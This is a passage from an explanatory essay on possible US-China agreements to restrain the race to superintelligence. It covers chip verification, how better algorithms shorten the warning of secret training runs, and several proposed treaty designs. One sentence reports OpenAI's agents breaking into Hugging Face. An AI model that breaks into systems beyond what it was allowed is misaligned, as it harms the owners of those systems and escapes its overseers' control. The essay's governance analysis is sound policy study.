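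There is less evidence that talk of a race has already changed what China does. Its goal for 2030 predates most of the American rhetoric, and Xu's reason for speeding up was that Chinese AI was behind. American restrictions on chips have probably had more influence than speeches. Yang argues that outside pressure will push China to develop its own chips and software, and China would want these for its industry even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. However, talk of a race helps American officials justify the restrictions, so it can affect China through them.

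Talk of a race may change what China is aiming for more than how fast it moves. A government that wants AI in its factories can accept being second. But if American officials persuade it that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, it can no longer accept second place, and it may decide to guard its best models and concentrate its chips in one project. The Allies' mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb shows that a government can race hard against a rival that is not close. If China did start such a project, officials in Washington would see the secrecy and concentration that Rendall and colleagues could not find in 2026, and would have much better reasons to believe in the race than they have now.

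## What an agreement would need to remove the fear

A government that fears a rival's secret breakthrough can hold back without trusting the rival, provided it is confident enough that the rival won't cheat successfully. Suppose it needs to be two-thirds sure of this, as in one of the earlier examples, and thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as not. If inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching an attempt in time to stop it, the chance of successful cheating falls from a half to a third, which is just low enough.

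Each government has to be able to detect a breach before its rival has a superintelligence, because finding out afterwards gains it nothing. It also has to know that keeping its word will not leave it behind, and that whoever eventually gains from superintelligence will have to share the benefits.

### What inspectors can check

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three firms supply the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. There they could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match, and cut the power if they still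 had doubts.

Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary service to customers, ideally without learning trade secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes one possible tool, a trusted AI inspector that would examine confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory of them erased. But IFP warns that none of these tools is mature and barely 50 people in the world work on them.

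Chips that companies already own are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a search by Epoch AI that located the buildings housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, but not of the other 4.5 million. The search covered only large sites and relied mostly on public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do much better. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, expects them to find about 98.5%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The missing 1.5% of today's stock would still be about 300,000 chips.

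Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. A new algorithm is even harder to detect, since a small team can develop it on a few machines and carry it away on a memory stick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to expose it. These methods might catch a programme with thousands of staff, but probably not one with a dozen loyal researchers.

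Some checks are physically possible but politically infeasible. For example, Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in mobile weapons.

### How better algorithms shorten the warning

Suppose a country secretly trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume it gets 40% of that speed. A training run of 10^27 operations then takes

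10^27 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about nine and a half months. If algorithms become four times as efficient, the country can train an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations, in under two and a half months.

Now suppose that inspectors take three months to find the site and governments take two more to agree on a response and carry it out. With the old algorithms, the governments stop the run more than four months before it would finish. With the new ones, the model is finished almost three weeks before the inspectors find the site.

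The cheat could instead use the gain in efficiency to hide better, by running fewer chips for the full nine and a half months.

| Efficiency of algorithms | Time needed with 100,000 chips | Chips needed for a run of nine and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 9.5 months | 100,000 |
| 4 times better | 2.4 months | 25,000 |
| 16 times better | 18 days | 6,250 |

These chips are about as fast as an H100, so the site in the bottom row would be too small for satellites to find reliably. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, that would take about two and a half years.

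Any fixed limit on the size of training runs therefore becomes looser over time. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a proposal to regulate systems trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and to review the figure as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10^24, which is above their proposed ban. With a lower limit, algorithms can improve further before permitted runs become dangerous, but prohibited runs are harder to find, because a thousand chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a month using only about one megawatt.

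### Keeping pace while keeping the rules

Governments also need enough time to respond to a breach after they discover it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause development while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it resumed two years later, it would have 16 times as many chips and need less than six months, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

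With less time to respond, the countries have to monitor each other more closely, which costs more. In Gan's model, an agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. In the main example, this condition holds for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But the danger should grow during any pause in which chips keep accumulating.

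A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This makes a fair agreement harder to design. The follower will resist terms that keep it in second place, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. But if the agreement lets it catch up, both sides will have less warning of a breach.

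An agreement could protect countries that comply by letting them keep advancing together under a limit that rises over time. A hidden project would then have to advance faster than the open ones with a small fraction of their chips. If everyone instead stops for decades, as Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, a hidden project can overtake them all even if its progress is slow.

### Promising to share before anyone has won

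A country that expects someone else to keep all the benefits of superintelligence has a reason to break the agreement and build superintelligence first. Bostrom's answer is his common good principle. As *Superintelligence 28* summarises it, people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply the principle through what Bostrom calls a windfall clause, a promise that profits above some enormous figure, such as a trillion dollars a year, will go to everyone.

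He wants people to make such commitments early, while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two governments are competing for 100 units of resources, and each values extra resources less the more it already has. For simplicity, let the value be the square root of the amount. An equal split gives each side a value of √50, or about 7.1. If each has an even chance of winning everything, competing is worth 5 on average, so both prefer to split.

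If one side later learns that it has a 90% chance of winning, competing is worth 9 to it. It will reject an equal split and demand at least 81 of the 100. Its rival, with a 10% chance, might accept almost any share. They can still make a deal, but the weaker side will get much less than it would have a year earlier, and may prefer sabotage.

However, additional resources might not lose their value so quickly in future. Bostrom notes that people now run out of time to enjoy more wealth, but that advanced technology might let them buy more time. He also concedes that early agreement is hard because few people yet see what is at stake.

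The larger difficulty is the commitment problem, since no court could enforce a windfall clause against a winner that dominated the world. A promise to share the gains is credible only if other countries keep some control over the technology, or if nobody gets far enough ahead to ignore them.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could learn to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures the next day, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by early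 August, when Willison, a software developer, wrote about it.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, said they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, and a third party that could check whether every company was complying (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

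By an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Even so, it is rare for so many senior people at competing companies to ask for the means to restrain their own industry. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording played down the risk of extinction. The softer wording probably won more signatures, but it let people sign without agreeing on when to slow down or by how much.

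### Three designs from 2026

IFP's report, partly a response to the letter, proposes that governments and companies decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would move computing power and staff into serving customers, finding new uses for AI, or safety work. IFP does not think the danger justifies a slowdown yet, and most of its 23 recommendations would be useful even if a slowdown were never justified. They include a public-private consortium to develop verification tools, contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, and joint guidelines with China.

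The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in a note for Forethought, proposing that a panel of experts declare when an intelligence explosion is beginning, ideally before any country has overwhelming power. The United States would promise in advance to respond to that declaration by pausing development of more advanced AI for one month and holding an international convention. Delegates would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital minds. A country with a lead of several months could pause for one and still be ahead, and MacAskill thinks the pause would also give rivals less reason to steal its models or attack.

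The most detailed design is Plan A, the course recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the principles Kokotajlo gives in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), developers would slow down, publish their research, let others catch up, and keep the arrangement reversible. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, then stop at the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on alignment.

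| Design | What it restricts | Who joins | How it meets a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Automated research above agreed levels of risk | American companies first, with talks between Washington and Beijing | Legal action at home, and intelligence work to detect breaches abroad |
| MacAskill | All frontier development, for one month | Countries that verifiably pause | Offenders cannot send delegates, and the new treaties may add penalties |
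| Plan A | AI above a shared, rising ceiling | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI or chip industries | Rivals destroy the offender's data centres |
| Scher and colleagues' draft of 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Sanctions, then disruption of the project if necessary |

IFP's plan is the easiest to begin, but it does the least to remove the fear. It would not penalise cautious countries, but IFP also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, and China may doubt that both aims are sincere. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say at his convention. He admits that the country might soon be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the results. He replies that it may honour them anyway, or that the treaties could reserve all further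 development for an international project. Only the second reply solves the commitment problem, but it would require the leading country to give up the most.

Plan A comes closest to meeting all the requirements. Inspectors would watch registered data centres, both sides would raise the ceiling together, and other countries would receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at only 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

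### Hidden projects and stored-up speed

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A keeps such a project behind by getting most of the permitted progress from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a hidden project could copy published algorithms but would still lack the data centres.

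Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this makes a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Any country that broke the rules could also start using algorithms that everyone had read about but promised not to run.

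Plan A proposes making retaliation easy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending permission. The threat of sabotage would become part of the agreement, and neither side would have to find hundreds of targets in its rival's homeland.

Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat, because a country that destroys a cheat's data centres can expect to lose its own in return. The cheat may already have copied its new model elsewhere. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the rival would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of its economy. A leader who hesitated for a few days could be too late.

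He suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. His other suggestion, to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly, seems a safer way to start. Hidden projects could more easily copy the progress, but if the agreement broke down, it would not release years of accumulated computing power. Governments could also change their minds later and build data centres, but it would be very hard for them to tear down ones that supported most of the economy.

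### Whether there is enough time

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years. If both estimates are right, governments would have to start almost immediately. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Kokotajlo's team expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

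Without that equipment, an agreement would have to be cruder. IFP expects governments would need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. A shutdown is easier to confirm than a limit on research, because a switched-off data centre uses almost no power. But a shutdown would stop the data centre's useful work, so few governments would accept one unless they were already frightened.

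A month is very little time to draft treaties on so many subjects, but MacAskill expects governments to do most of the work beforehand. If an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, the convention would come too late unless the pause began automatically. If no explosion happened, his plan would do little about dangers that built up gradually.

An agreement can also become less safe the longer it lasts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and more people will be able to break an AI treaty as chips and algorithms get cheaper every year. Plan A therefore proposes solving alignment within a decade or two, before the agreement fails. Scher and colleagues would wait as long as safety required. That makes sense if racing is nearly certain to be fatal, but it leaves more time for someone to break the agreement.

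### Who controls the treaty body

A body able to inspect every data centre and decide who may train advanced AI could become as powerful as the winner of a race. If it alone could build superintelligence, it would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, and whoever captured it would gain everything the agreement was meant to deny them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an executive council of the United States and China. They acknowledge that it would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

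Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results, with no global regulator. But the members would still have to decide together when to raise the ceiling and which algorithms to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for these decisions. Smaller countries would have little say in them. Around 2040, the plan would also hand final control over nuclear weapons to AI systems that researchers had judged fully aligned. If the researchers were wrong, no government could easily take that control back.

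One safeguard is to let any major party stop dangerous development but let no party restart it alone. Nobody could then use the treaty body to build a superintelligence against the others' wishes. But under Plan A, the power to stop development would also let China switch off most of the American economy during a quarrel over Taiwan, and let the United States do the same to China. To limit that danger, the off switches should cover only the chips that companies use for advanced AI research. Inspectors would first have to learn to tell those chips apart from the ones that serve everyone else.
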